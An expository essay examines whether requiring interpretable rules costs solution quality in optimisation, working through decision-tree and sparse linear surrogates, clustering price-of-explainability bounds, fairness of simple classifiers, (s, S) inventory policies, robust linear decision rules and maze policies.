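# Whether Interpretability and Solution Quality Trade Off in Optimisation

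## Interpretability, performance and the claim that they conflict

Mathematical optimisation uses computation to find the best option that satisfies a set of constraints, such as the cheapest production plan or the shortest delivery route. Companies and public bodies rely on it for problems with far more possible answers than anyone could compare by hand. The answers are often very good but hard to understand. *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* (Goerigk and Hartisch, 2022) describes a typical case, in which a factory's planning software returns a production plan of type A today after returning one of type B yesterday. The planner can show the workers the equations used in the software, but neither the planner nor the workers can explain why the new figures led to a different type of plan. The workers therefore cannot tell when to expect overtime or a weekend shift.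 Goerigk and Hartisch argue that people lose trust in such plans, which then go largely unused.

One remedy is to replace the software's answers with a rule the workers can follow themselves. The usual worry is that such a rule must give worse plans, but whether this is true depends a good deal on what "follow" and "worse" mean.

### Instances, solvers and rules

An *instance* is one case of an optimisation problem with its own data, such as today's orders, costs and machine hours. A *feasible solution* is any answer that satisfies the constraints, such as a plan that needs no more machine hours than the factory has. The *objective* is the quantity to minimise or maximise, such as total cost. A *solver* is software that takes an instance and searches for the feasible solution with the best objective value. If X is the set of feasible solutions and c lists the costs, the solver searches for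 the x in X that minimises c·x.

The solver is a *black box* to people who cannot follow how it gets from data to answer. *Interpretable Optimization* (2025), a review from Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, points out that this black box is unusual because a person wrote the model and every part of it is readable. Only the link from those parts to the solution is obscure. Engineers who plan a power grid, for example, may understand its physics well and still be unable to tell from the finished plan which new lines relieve congestion and which serve new renewable generation.

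An *optimisation rule* maps instances to solutions, so that nobody has to solve each instance afresh. An *interpretable surrogate* is an optimisation rule simple enough for its users to follow. To build one, Goerigk and Hartisch collect N past or expected instances with costs c₁ to c_N, fix a set of rules that count as simple, and search that set for the rule a with the smallest total cost, c₁·a(c₁) + … + c_N·a(c_N). They claim only that people can follow the resulting rule, not the search, which can be as opaque as any other optimisation.

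### How to read a tree and a linear rule

A *decision tree* is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in a *leaf*, which holds the answer. Goerigk and Hartisch give a small example in which a manager must pick two of five projects as cheaply as possible, and the costs change from case to case. The two questions in their tree are whether project 2 costs more than 5.5 and whether project 3 costs more than 6.

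| | Project 3 costs 6 or less | Project 3 costs more than 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Project 2 costs 5.5 or less** | choose 2 and 3 | choose 2 and 5 |
| **Project 2 costs more than 5.5** | choose 3 and 5 | choose 1 and 5 |

The manager can apply this tree without a computer and can see why it makes sense. It selects projects 2 and 3 when they are cheap, and otherwise falls back on 5 and then on 1. But it does not use the costs of projects 1, 4 and 5, so it can choose a more expensive selection than necessary. In one of the ten instances used to build the tree, the five projects cost 7, 1, 7, 3 and 7. The tree selects projects 2 and 5, at a cost of 8, when 2 and 4 would have cost 4.

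Over all ten instances, the tree's choices cost 63. A solver that treats each instance separately reaches a total of 53, and the best fixed choice, projects 3 and 5 every time, costs 93. The difference of 10 between the tree and the solver is the *price of interpretability* here, the solution quality lost by accepting only interpretable rules. Researchers also report such results as a *scaled score*, on which the best single fixed solution counts as 0 and the optimum of every instance as 1. The tree improves on the fixed choice by 30 out of a possible 40, so it scores 0.75.

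A *sparse linear rule* is a weighted sum in which only a few inputs have nonzero weights. Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten (2026), in *Sparse Linear Surrogates for Interpretable Budget Allocation*, introduce theirs with the example of a factory that splits its monthly budget between machine maintenance and product innovation. If f is the share of production activities that machine failures disrupt, and b is the share of the budget for maintenance, the rule is b = 0.6f + 0.2. Maintenance gets 20 per cent of the budget when there is no disruption, and six percentage points more for every ten-point increase in disruption. It therefore gets 26 per cent in a month with f = 0.1 and 50 per cent in a month with f = 0.5. A decision tree that only checks whether f exceeds 0.5 would have to give both months the same share, and a deeper tree would still only approximate the line in smaller steps. A tree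 is presumably the better fit where the right answer jumps at some threshold.

A large coefficient normally marks an influential input, and its sign gives the direction of the influence. But Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that when two inputs rise and fall together, a coefficient no longer shows how much its own input contributes. A planner can still compute the answer from such a rule, but can't reliably tell from the coefficients which input mattered.

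### Why size is only a proxy

Researchers mostly measure how simple a rule is by its size. For a linear rule, they count the non-zero coefficients. For a tree, they count the leaves or take the depth, which is the largest number of questions on the way to any leaf. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes that the number of leaves equals the number of separate if-then rules a reader could write out from the tree. These measures are objective and easy to compute, and an optimiser can limit them. Comprehension is harder to measure, and *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) calls interpretability "hard to define and even harder to quantify".

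Two trees of the same size can differ in how many questions their users must learn. The project tree has four leaves but only two questions, because Goerigk and Hartisch require the second question to be the same on both branches. If the second question differs between branches, users of a tree that also has four leaves and depth two must learn three questions.

The content of the questions probably matters more than their number. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because "income" is below 40,000 and "character" is too low. This explanation could hardly be shorter, but an applicant who does not know what the bank means by "character" understands only half of it. The right wording also depends on the reader. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (Goerigk, Hartisch and colleagues, 2024) observes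 that a courier who knows Chicago needs only a few landmarks to find the way, while a tourist who has just landed at O'Hare airport would do better with a specific route. Experiments on people are needed to find out what they understand, because counting a tree's leaves cannot show this.

### Interpretability and explainability

Goerigk and Hartisch take their definition of *interpretability* from machine learning. A rule is interpretable if people can follow it to work out the answer for a given instance. *Explainability* is a weaker requirement, met when someone can justify an answer after it has been found.

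*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) gives an example of an after-the-fact justification. A health authority uses a solver to decide where to open facilities, and the residents of one district ask why they got none. The reply is that the model would have opened one if the district's population were 10 per cent higher. This may be true and even useful, but it answers only one question about one plan, and it does not let the residents work out where facilities will go when the figures change next year. Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten use a decision tree as a computational shortcut to find such replies quickly. The people who receive the replies are not meant to read the tree, so using a decision tree does not by itself make a method interpretable.

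Anyone who has a followable rule can use it to explain a particular answer, but a set of explanations rarely adds up to a rule, a point that Goerigk and colleagues take from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. What counts as a followable rule also depends on the audience. Goerigk and Hartisch concede that the simplex algorithm, a standard step-by-step procedure for problems with linear costs and constraints, is one for someone trained to carry it out.

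An explanation leaves the solver's answer unchanged and so cannot make it worse, whereas a surrogate replaces that answer with its own, which may be worse. The supposed conflict is therefore between performance and interpretability. People who want only explanations can avoid it, but they will not know in advance what the solver will return.

### Three meanings of performance

If the manager with the five projects asks how well the tree performs, one possible answer is to give the totals of 63 and 53. These measure *value on a fully known objective*, meaning that the instances and their costs are all known and the only open question is how close the rule comes to the best possible total.

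The manager, however, will use the tree on cases that nobody has seen yet, so the measure that matters is its *value on new cases*. To estimate this, researchers split their instances, usually called scenarios in this context, into *training scenarios* for building the rule and *test scenarios* for judging it. A rule can do well on the training scenarios because it fits accidental patterns that do not recur in the test scenarios, which is called *overfitting*. Goerigk and colleagues saw this in their budget experiments. With ten training scenarios, the linear rules from their exact method improved on those scenarios as the number of non-zero coefficients grew, and came close to the optimum with 24 non-zero coefficients. On the test scenarios, the same method showed clear signs of overfitting. A ranking of rules by training value therefore may not hold on new cases. Goerigk and Hartisch point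 out that a tree may even do better on new cases than a free choice among the same number of solutions, although the free choice has the advantage on the training scenarios.

Solution quality can also mean *value after people have carried the solution out*. This can differ from the value calculated on paper, because the staff who execute a plan may misapply it, improve on it or ignore it. Experiments in this field seldom measure it. Goerigk and colleagues, for instance, study rules that tell a driver which city districts to cross, and in what order, but let the driver choose the streets. In their tests, a computer picked the best route through those districts every time. They state that they assume a competent user and leave differences between users out of the experiments. Their results are therefore evidence about how the rules perform on new cases, but not about how well drivers would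 follow them.

### Three meanings of robustness

"Robust" is just as loose a word. It may mean robust to *misread inputs*. Suppose project 3 is expensive and project 2 costs 5.6 but is recorded as 5.4. The tree now selects projects 2 and 5 instead of 1 and 5, so an error of 0.2 has changed half the selection. How much worse this selection is depends on the price of project 1. The linear budget rule changes more gradually, since an error of five points in the disruption rate shifts the maintenance share by three.

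Robustness may also refer to *unseen cases*, meaning how little quality falls between training and test scenarios. This is easy to confuse with how good a solution is on new cases. A plan that is equally mediocre on both sets of scenarios is robust in this sense, but a rule that does better in training and loses some of that advantage on the test scenarios may still be the better choice.

Finally, *circumstances may change a little* once the solution is in use, even when the inputs are correct and the case is familiar. If a street closes, a driver whose rule prescribed only districts can go around it, but a rule that prescribed a complete route gives no further guidance. Goerigk and colleagues give this leeway as one of their reasons for prescribing less. Solvers have a related weakness, because when the data change, the new optimum can look completely different from the old one, and the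 people on the shop floor have to start again. Goerigk and Hartisch count this among the causes of low acceptance.

A single rule can have one of these properties and lack another. A driver who takes the same route every day is unaffected by errors in traffic data, because the route does not depend on that data, but one closed street makes the route unusable.

### The presumed conflict

The argument for a conflict is that a rule people can follow must leave out some of the data or some of the possible answers, whereas a solver need not. Goerigk and colleagues wrote in October 2026, in their work on counterfactual explanations, that interpretable methods often require simplifications, which bring a potential loss of solution quality compared with black-box methods such as industrial solvers. They do not claim that the loss always occurs. In machine learning, where the same debate is older,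 researchers sometimes measure a loss. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with an interpretable model that adds up one curve per input. The black box scored 0.917 and the interpretable model 0.900 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

*Interpretable Optimization* takes the opposite view, that "interpretability does not come at a cost for performance", because most problems have models that are both accurate and interpretable. This claim is about machine learning and relies on Rudin. The review is more guarded about optimisation, where it recommends using simplified models alongside the full model, even if they lose some accuracy.

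Part of the dispute may be over whether to judge the trade-off in theory or in practice. Rossberg and colleagues call the trade-off contentious and report that its critics consider it sound in theory but rare in practice. Quality scores also leave out the effort of setting up a model. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), an interpretable model that matches a black box takes a good deal of specialist knowledge to set up, so an organisation may keep the accuracy but use up experts' time.

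The two sides also do not always measure the same thing. Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten consider a solver working on a stated objective, whereas Rudin's claim is about predictions for new cases, where the black box is itself an estimate and can be wrong.

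## Why a restriction cannot improve a fully known objective

When a planner knows the objective and all the data, restricting the choice to rules that people can follow cannot improve the best solution. Let A be the set of all optimisation rules, S the subset that people can follow, and C(a) the total cost of rule a over the instances. The smallest C(a) in S is never below the smallest C(a) in A, because the best rule in S also belongs to A. The price of interpretability is therefore zero or positive. It is zero when S contains one of the best rules in A, as it does in some problems.

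The argument works for any two sets of rules where one contains the other. Splitting one leaf of a three-leaf tree and giving both halves the old answer produces a four-leaf tree that makes the same choices, so the best four-leaf tree is at least as good as the best three-leaf tree. A fixed choice is a tree with one leaf, so in the five-project example an exact search could only have put the tree's total between those of the fixed choice and the solver.

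### The premises

The argument relies on four premises:

- The simple rules are a subset of the unrestricted ones. People who follow a simple rule must have no information and no freedom of action that the unrestricted rule lacks. A driver who is told only which districts to cross has more freedom than one with a fixed route, so a comparison of the two breaks this premise.
- The search minimises the cost that the organisation will really pay, on the right instances and with correct inputs. If the costs are only estimates, a freer search also has more room to fit the errors in them.
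- The search is exact. A solver that stops early in a very large set may return something worse than the best simple rule.
- People carry out both solutions as written.

A simple rule can outperform an unrestricted one only if at least one of these premises fails, so anyone who reports such a gain should be able to say which failed.

### Price and scaled score

For costs, the scaled score is (fixed − rule) / (fixed − optimum), where "fixed" is the cost of the best single fixed solution. The percentage gap to the optimum is (rule − optimum) / optimum. The two measures can rank the same rules differently.

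| Optimum | Best fixed plan | Rule | Scaled score | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 105 | 0.75 | 5% |
| 100 | 102 | 101.5 | 0.25 | 1.5% |
| 53 (five projects) | 93 | 63 | 0.75 | 19% |

The rule in the second row wastes the least money of the three, despite its poor score. Its score is low because the fixed plan was already within 2 per cent of the optimum, which left little to gain. The first and third rows have the same score but very different prices. The price is the share of the gap that remains open (1 − score) multiplied by the size of the gap relative to the optimum. In the first row this is 0.25 × 20%, or 5%.

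A reader who sees only a score of 0.25 can't tell whether the loss is trivial or severe. The score is also undefined when the fixed plan is optimal, because the denominator is then zero. On the training scenarios, an exact search that is allowed to choose the fixed plan never scores below 0, but on test scenarios a rule can do worse than the fixed plan and get a negative score.

### Building a model in steps

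In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Delarue, Jaillet and Martin start from the observation that people read a model piece by piece. An *interpretable step* is one small change, such as setting a single coefficient in a linear formula or splitting one leaf of a tree. A *path* is a sequence of these steps from an empty model to the finished one. They measure a model's complexity by the number of steps on its shortest path, which agrees with the usual counts of coefficients in linear formulas and splits in trees.

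Finding the most accurate model within each complexity limit produces a *Pareto front*, the set of models that can't be made more accurate without becoming less interpretable. A looser limit allows every model that a tighter one does, so the best model's error can only fall or stay the same as the limit rises.

Their toy example predicts a child's age from height and weight, which are strongly correlated. The mean squared error is 2.04 with no coefficients, 0.42 with the best single coefficient and 0.25 with two. The best formula, in standardised units, is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight. Someone who learns this formula height first passes through an intermediate model with an error of 1.13. Starting with weight gives an intermediate model that predicts heavier children are younger, and its error of 4.74 is higher than the error with no coefficients. Choosing the best possible change at each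 step gives errors of 0.42 and then 0.39, so the first step is better than in either of the other orders, but the final model is worse.

To compare such paths, Bertsimas and colleagues define an *interpretability loss*, which is the sum of the errors of all the models along the path, with the error at step k weighted by γᵏ. A large γ favours short paths, and a γ close to zero favours paths that are accurate from the first step. They then minimise the final error plus λ times this loss, and vary λ to trace the front. This method can miss part of the front, possibly including a reasonable compromise. If a model lies above the straight line between two others, then for any λ, one of those two has a lower weighted sum.

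### How a threshold tree loses quality

Set inclusion shows that a restriction cannot improve the objective, but not how much worse it can make the result. Researchers have worked out how large this loss can become for clustering, which divides a set of points, such as a supermarket's customers, into k groups, each with a centre. *K-medians* clustering minimises the sum of the distances from the points to their centres, where a distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each feature. *K-means* clustering uses squared straight-line distances instead. The unrestricted solution assigns every point to its nearest centre, and which centre is nearest may depend on all the features at once.

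*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) studies clustering with a *threshold tree*, in which each question compares one feature with a threshold and each of the k leaves is one cluster. It uses a family of examples to show how requiring such a tree worsens the clustering. In the example with three features, cluster A contains the points (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and cluster B contains their negatives. The k-medians centres are (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). Every point is one unit from its centre, so the distances sum to 6.

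A tree with two leaves can test only one feature. Whichever feature it tests, each cluster has one point with the value 0, and no threshold can separate two equal values. Splitting on whether the first feature is below −0.5, for example, puts the point (0, −1, −1) with cluster A. The k-medians objective then rises to 10, even with both centres moved to their best new positions, and no other single cut does better. With d features, the ratio of the tree's objective to the optimum in this example is 2 − 1/d. Dasgupta and colleagues also proved that for two clusters the best single cut always gives an objective of at most twice the k-medians optimum.

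Adding a third leaf removes the loss. Of the four points on A's side of the cut, only the misplaced one has a second feature below −0.5. A question about that feature sends the point to its own leaf, also labelled B, and the cost returns to 6. The user now has to learn two questions instead of one to tell the clusters apart.

### The worst case for more clusters

Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* that, for k-medians with k clusters, some tree with k leaves has an objective value at most 1 + H(k−1) times the unrestricted optimum, where H(k−1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k−1). This factor is 2 for two clusters, 2.83 for four and 3.83 for ten. Their algorithm takes an unrestricted clustering and draws thresholds at random, keeping those that separate centres still in the same leaf. The bound holds for the average objective value of these trees,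 so at least one tree must meet it.

The sum comes from a particular arrangement of centres. Suppose k = 4 and a point lies 1 unit from its own centre and 1,000 units from each of the other three, in different directions. A random threshold is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the first cut has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of separating the point from its own centre. That would leave the point about 1,000 units from its new centre, so the risk adds about 1/3 to its expected distance from its assigned centre. If the cut instead removes one of the distant centres, the probability of separation rises to about 1 in 2,000 at the next cut and 1 in 1,000 at the last, which adds about 1/2 and 1. Adding the original distance of 1 gives an expected distance of about 2.83.

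Gupta and colleagues proved that no arrangement is worse than this for their algorithm. They also constructed data on which every tree with k leaves has an objective value at least about ln k times the optimum, so for large k no other algorithm can offer a much better guarantee. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI research agent that proved that a procedure without randomness can reach the same 1 + H(k−1) guarantee when the number of clusters or features is fixed.

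The ratio can be much higher for k-means, because squaring the distances penalises a misplaced point more heavily. Gupta and colleagues put the worst case between order k and order k ln ln k, and *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) still lists these as the best known bounds.

All these bounds depend on which trees count as simple. A limit on depth can be far more restrictive than a limit on leaves. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example with four clusters, in which the data are the origin and one point a unit along each of three axes. Putting each point in its own cluster gives an objective value of zero. A tree of depth three can do this, but a tree of depth two cannot, although it has room for four leaves. Its objective value is positive, so no finite ratio to the optimum can bound the loss. Argov and Wagner point to earlier work on a looser definition that allows slanted cuts, which compare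 a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. Trees with such cuts can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, but they are arguably harder to explain.

### What extra leaves buy on real data

Losses on real data are usually much smaller than the worst case. Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian (2020), in *ExKMC*, tested threshold trees on ten real and two artificial datasets. Trees with one leaf per cluster typically had a k-means objective 5 to 30 per cent higher than the clusterings from standard k-means software. Their method then adds leaves one at a time, each where it lowers the objective most, and lets several leaves share a cluster. With two to four times as many leaves as clusters, the trees came within 1 to 2 per cent of the standard software on eleven datasets. The exception was CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, where they suspect that single pixels are too poor as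 features to describe the clusters.

The extra leaves make the explanation longer. In an example with four groups of newsgroup posts, the small tree uses three words and the expanded one uses seven. The experiments did not test whether readers find seven words much harder than three.

These percentages are also only estimates of how much the restriction to trees worsens the clustering. Finding the best k-means clustering is so hard that the standard software only searches for a good one, and a tree could in principle beat the one it finds. The search for a tree can also miss the best tree. CLTree, one of the rival methods in the tests, sometimes did worse on the k-means objective when it had more leaves, which an exact search would never do.

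### Simple classifiers, accuracy and fairness

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved that, under certain conditions, every simple rule for ranking applicants has a more complex replacement that is both more accurate and better for the disadvantaged group. Under those conditions, an organisation has no reason to accept a less accurate, simple rule for the sake of fairness.

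In their model, each applicant has a set of yes-or-no features and a true score. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a decision tree does. It ranks the cells by average score and admits applicants from the top cell down. *Efficiency* is the average true score of those admitted, and *equity* is the share of them from the disadvantaged group.

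One of their examples has two features. Applicants with both features score 1, and everyone else scores close to 0. Suppose that applicants are split equally between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, and that the features are independent within each group. In the advantaged group, 90 per cent have the first feature and 80 per cent have the second, compared with 10 and about 20 per cent in the disadvantaged group. If a college looks only at the first feature, its top cell contains half of all applicants, with an average score of about 0.74 and a disadvantaged share of 10 per cent.

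The better rule first admits the disadvantaged applicants who have both features, about 1 per cent of all applicants, and then the rest of the cell. If the college admits only 1 per cent, the average score rises from 0.74 to 1 and the disadvantaged share from 10 to 100 per cent. The advantage shrinks as the college admits more people, and it disappears at 50 per cent, where both rules admit the same applicants. The theorem guarantees only that the replacement is never worse at any admission rate and is better on both measures for at least one rate.

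A college can't get the same result by ranking everyone on their true scores. If it admits the 37 per cent of applicants who have both features, fewer than 3 per cent of those admitted are disadvantaged, compared with 10 per cent under the simple rule. However, ignoring the second feature makes group membership informative about scores. Among applicants with the first feature, the advantaged average about 0.8 and the disadvantaged about 0.2. A college that cares only about scores therefore has a reason to rank the advantaged above the disadvantaged, which it didn't have when it could see both features.

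The proof assumes that an applicant's true score depends only on the features and not on the group. Every combination of features must occur in both groups, and the higher a combination scores, the more common it must be in the advantaged group relative to the disadvantaged one. Different sets of applicants must not share an average score by coincidence, and at least one cell of the simple rule must contain applicants with different true scores. The replacement may use group membership, which the law forbids in some settings, and it may have to treat identical applicants differently by lottery.

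Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* drops the assumption that high-scoring combinations are relatively more common among the advantaged. It also measures fairness by errors, giving errors that hurt the disadvantaged group at least as much weight as errors that hurt the advantaged group. Simple rules can still be improved in both accuracy and fairness, but the proof does not cover linear classifiers.

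Both proofs also assume that the average score of every cell is known. A real college has to estimate these averages from past students, and a very small cell may contain hardly any. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that designers often choose a simpler model to avoid the overfitting this can cause.

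## Problems whose best solution is already simple

In some problems, one of the best possible rules is one that people can follow, so requiring interpretability does not reduce solution quality. Researchers have proved this for only a few kinds of problem, and the proofs depend on assumptions that are easy to violate. The classic case is deciding when a shop should restock.

### Two numbers for a stockroom

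A shop counts its stock of one product every evening and decides how much to order. Each order costs a fixed amount K for delivery, plus c per unit. Leftover units cost money to store. When the shelf is empty, customers wait for the next delivery, and the shop pays a penalty per unit per day. The shop needs a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state of a process that unfolds over time. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf proved that the best policy needs only two numbers, s and S, rather than a long table with a different order for each stock level. Under this *(s, S) policy*, when the stock falls below s, the shop orders enough to bring it up to S, and otherwise it orders nothing.

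*Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control* (Feinberg, 2016) sets out the assumptions. Demand on different days is independent and follows the same known distribution. Deliveries arrive immediately and can be of any size, and customers always wait. The costs of storage and waiting are convex, so each further unit in stock or on backlog costs at least as much as the one before. If the shop plans for a limited number of days, a large backlog must also cost more per day than the missing goods are worth. Otherwise the shop might do best to order nothing and pay the penalties.

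Suppose first that the shop plans for a single day. Demand is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 units, a unit costs 1 to buy and 1 to store, a waiting customer costs 9, and a delivery costs 45. Let G(y) be the expected cost of starting the day with y units, including their purchase price but not the delivery. Then G(y) = 130 + 0.05(y − 80)², which is lowest at S = 80. With 60 units in stock, ordering 20 more would save 20, which is less than the 45 for delivery, but with 40 units, ordering 40 more would save 80, which is more. The break-even point is s = 50, where an order of 30 units saves exactly 45.

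Over several days, G must also include the expected cost of all later days. A shop with fewer than 50 units will pay for a delivery anyway, so this cost, excluding the price of the units, is flat at 175. From 50 units it falls to 130 at 80 units, then rises. This curve is not convex because it is flat before it falls, so adding it to the day's own costs could give G a second dip to the right of S. If the drop into that dip were larger than K, two numbers could not describe the best policy, because a shop with stock near the top of the hump between the dips should order more while a shop with somewhat less stock should not.

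Scarf ruled this out by showing that G is *K-convex*. For any two stock levels y < y′, a K-convex curve never rises above the straight line from its own height at y to a point K above its height at y′. In symbols, for every θ between 0 and 1,

G(θy + (1 − θ)y′) ≤ θG(y) + (1 − θ)(G(y′) + K).

The curve of G may therefore have humps, but to the right of S, the stock level where G is lowest, they are too low to justify a delivery. *Stochastic Inventory Control*, a chapter of lecture notes, shows how this implies the two-number form. The other number, s, is the lowest stock level at which G is exactly K above its minimum.

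- Between s and S, the line in the definition is horizontal, because both of its ends are at height G(S) + K. The curve cannot rise above it, so an order would save at most K.
- Above S, compare any stock level with a higher level y′. The line from S to the point K above G(y′) never exceeds G(y′) + K, so moving up to y′ also saves at most K.
- Below s, the curve is always more than K above its minimum, since it rises without limit as the backlog grows and does not cross that height again. Ordering up to S always pays.

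The rest of the proof works backwards from the last day. If the cost of the later days is K-convex, averaging over random demand, adding the day's convex costs and choosing the best order keep it K-convex. An (s, S) policy is therefore optimal on every earlier day, although s and S may differ from day to day. *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem* extends the result to an unlimited number of days, where the same s and S can be used every day.

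### When customers do not wait

The result fails if deliveries take several days and customers who find an item out of stock go elsewhere. If customers wait, the shop can still use the same kind of rule despite the delay by applying it to its *inventory position*, which is its stock, minus any backlog, plus everything on order. This works because the stock when a new order arrives will be today's position minus the demand in between.

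If customers leave, that subtraction no longer works. For example, two shops might each sell exactly 5 units a day and have an inventory position of 10.

| | Stock after three days if customers wait | Stock after three days if customers leave |
|---|---|---|
| **10 units on the shelf now** | −5 | 0 |
| **10 units arriving on day three** | −5 | 5 |

The second shop loses its first ten sales and then has five units left over, so it needs a smaller order than the first. The best policy depends on when each outstanding order will arrive. With a delay of four days and 50 possible values for the stock and for each order, there are more than 300 million states. Xin and Goldberg (2014), in *Optimality gap of constant-order policies decays exponentially in the lead time*, credit Karlin and Scarf (1958) with finding that order-up-to rules are no longer optimal. Those rules are (s, S) policies with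 K = 0, so the fixed cost does not cause the failure.

A simple rule then costs more than the optimal one, but the difference can be small. Order-up-to rules are close to optimal when a lost sale is very expensive. When deliveries take very long, even ordering the same amount every day without looking at the stock is close to optimal. *Asymptotic Optimality of Constant-Order Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Models* (2012) explains that so much random demand occurs before the order arrives that "being smart" gains almost nothing. Xin and Goldberg proved that the relative gap to the optimum shrinks exponentially as the delivery time grows, though their guarantee weakens as lost sales become more expensive.

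In *Asymptotic Optimality of Projected Inventory Level Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Systems*, Moradi, Arts and Drent (2025) study a rule that handles both extremes at once. The shop orders just enough to bring the expected stock at the time of delivery up to a fixed target. They proved that, for very long delays and a high enough cost of lost sales, the best such rule comes arbitrarily close to the optimum. The shop has only one number to set, but it must calculate the expected stock from all outstanding orders, so the rule is harder to follow by hand than an order-up-to rule.

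### Linear rules and the worst case

Scarf's shop minimises its average cost. *Robust optimisation* instead minimises the worst cost possible when the uncertain data stay within known limits. A popular restriction in this field is the *linear decision rule*, which makes each later decision a constant plus a weighted sum of the data observed so far.

Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo (2009), in *Optimality of Affine Policies in Multi-stage Robust Optimization*, proved that such rules achieve the best possible worst case under the following conditions:

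- A single quantity, such as the stock of one product, describes the system, and it changes linearly with each decision and each disturbance.
- Each disturbance lies in a known interval, whatever the others do.
- Each decision lies between fixed limits.
- The cost of the decisions is linear, and the cost of the resulting state is convex.

This is surprising because the best decision, as a function of the current stock, has three pieces. It is to order as much as allowed when the stock is very low, as little as allowed when it is very high, and enough to reach a target in between. A linear rule cannot reproduce these bends, but matching them is unnecessary as long as the rule avoids exceeding the worst-case cost.

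For example, a shop starts the week with 100 units, and demand will be between 0 and 200. Once it knows the demand, it can order up to 100 more units for waiting customers and for stock. Each unit left over after the delivery costs 1, and each unit still missing costs 3. The best policy is to order nothing if demand d is at most 100, and d − 100 units otherwise. Its worst case is a week without customers, which leaves 100 units and costs 100. The linear rule "order half of this week's demand" leaves 100 − d/2 units, so its worst-case cost is also 100. The best fixed order, 50 units regardless of demand, has a worst-case cost of 150.

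The linear rule is still wasteful in ordinary weeks. If demand is exactly 100, it orders 50 units that nobody needs. If all levels of demand are equally likely, it costs 50 on average, compared with 25 for the best policy. No linear rule can match that 25, because doing so requires ordering nothing until demand passes 100 and then one unit for each further unit of demand. Requiring a linear rule therefore leaves the worst-case cost unchanged but raises the average cost. Bertsimas and colleagues also found that slight changes to their conditions are enough to produce counterexamples.

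### Linear rules with few coefficients

A linear rule can be hard to follow because by the fiftieth period it may use 49 past observations, each with its own weight. Lu and Sturt (2022) showed in *On the Sparsity of Optimal Linear Decision Rules in Robust Optimization* that for one widely studied class of problems, most of these weights can be zero.

In this class, E factories supply one warehouse over T periods. Demand in each period lies in its own interval, so the possible demands form a box (*box uncertainty*). The company must meet all demand immediately and keep the warehouse stock between two limits. Each factory has a maximum output per period and for the whole season. The aim is to minimise the worst-case production cost. A linear rule for this problem has ET(T + 1)/2 coefficients. Lu and Sturt proved that, whenever an optimal linear rule exists, at least one has no more than 2 +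 8E + 10T + 6ET non-zero coefficients.

The bound is of little use for short seasons. With three factories, it exceeds the total number of coefficients up to 18 periods, and with 24 periods it allows 698 non-zero coefficients out of 900. But the total grows quadratically with the number of periods and the bound only linearly, so with 104 periods, or two a week for a year, the bound is 2,938 out of 16,380. In Lu and Sturt's experiments with three factories and two decisions a week, only about 3 per cent of the coefficients were non-zero, which is fewer than two per production decision. A factory manager could understand any one of these decisions, but could hardly understand the whole plan, which contains more than 300 of them.

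The proof uses the fact that finding the best linear rule is itself a linear optimisation problem, with the rule's coefficients as unknowns. If such a problem has an optimum and its feasible set has corners, one of the corners is optimal. Each corner is the unique solution to a system of equations. In the factory problem, Lu and Sturt rearrange these equations into three groups. Each equation in the first group sets one coefficient to zero. Each equation in the second sets a weighted sum of coefficients to zero, and no coefficient appears in more than one of these sums. The equations in the third group can take any form, but their number grows only in proportion to T.

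There cannot be more non-zero coefficients than equations containing them, or the equations would not determine them uniquely. A zero-sum equation that contains any non-zero coefficient must contain at least two, since one alone could not add up to zero. So there are at most half as many of these equations as non-zero coefficients, and the unrestricted equations must make up the rest. The number of non-zero coefficients is therefore at most twice the number of unrestricted equations.

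The theorem compares linear rules only with each other, so a nonlinear rule could still be better. Lu and Sturt wanted sparse rules mainly to save computing time and memory, whereas the sparse budget rules for machine maintenance are meant for people to read.

### Mazes with box-shaped obstacles

In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) proved that a decision tree can represent an optimal policy for a maze, so using one loses no solution quality. In the two-dimensional version, a robot moves up, down, left or right on a grid and tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The k obstacles are rectangles with sides parallel to the grid, and the designer knows their positions. The optimal policy gives the first step of a shortest route from every position.

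A simple version can be found by first extending the sides of every obstacle into straight lines across the whole maze and drawing two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangular cells, each either entirely free or entirely blocked. Within a free cell, the order of the steps does not affect the length of the route, so a robot that has to go three steps right and two up has ten equally short routes. Mansour and colleagues use this freedom to bend any shortest route, without lengthening it, so that it runs through the corners where the lines cross. They then need to calculate only the shortest distance from each corner to the goal.

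The tree first locates the robot's cell by repeatedly halving the list of vertical lines and then the list of horizontal ones. It then compares the cell's four corners by the distance to each corner plus the remaining distance from there. With ten obstacles there are 21 lines in each direction, so the tree needs about ten comparisons to find the cell and three to choose a corner. For a maze in d dimensions, the tree's depth grows at most in proportion to log k + 2ᵈ.

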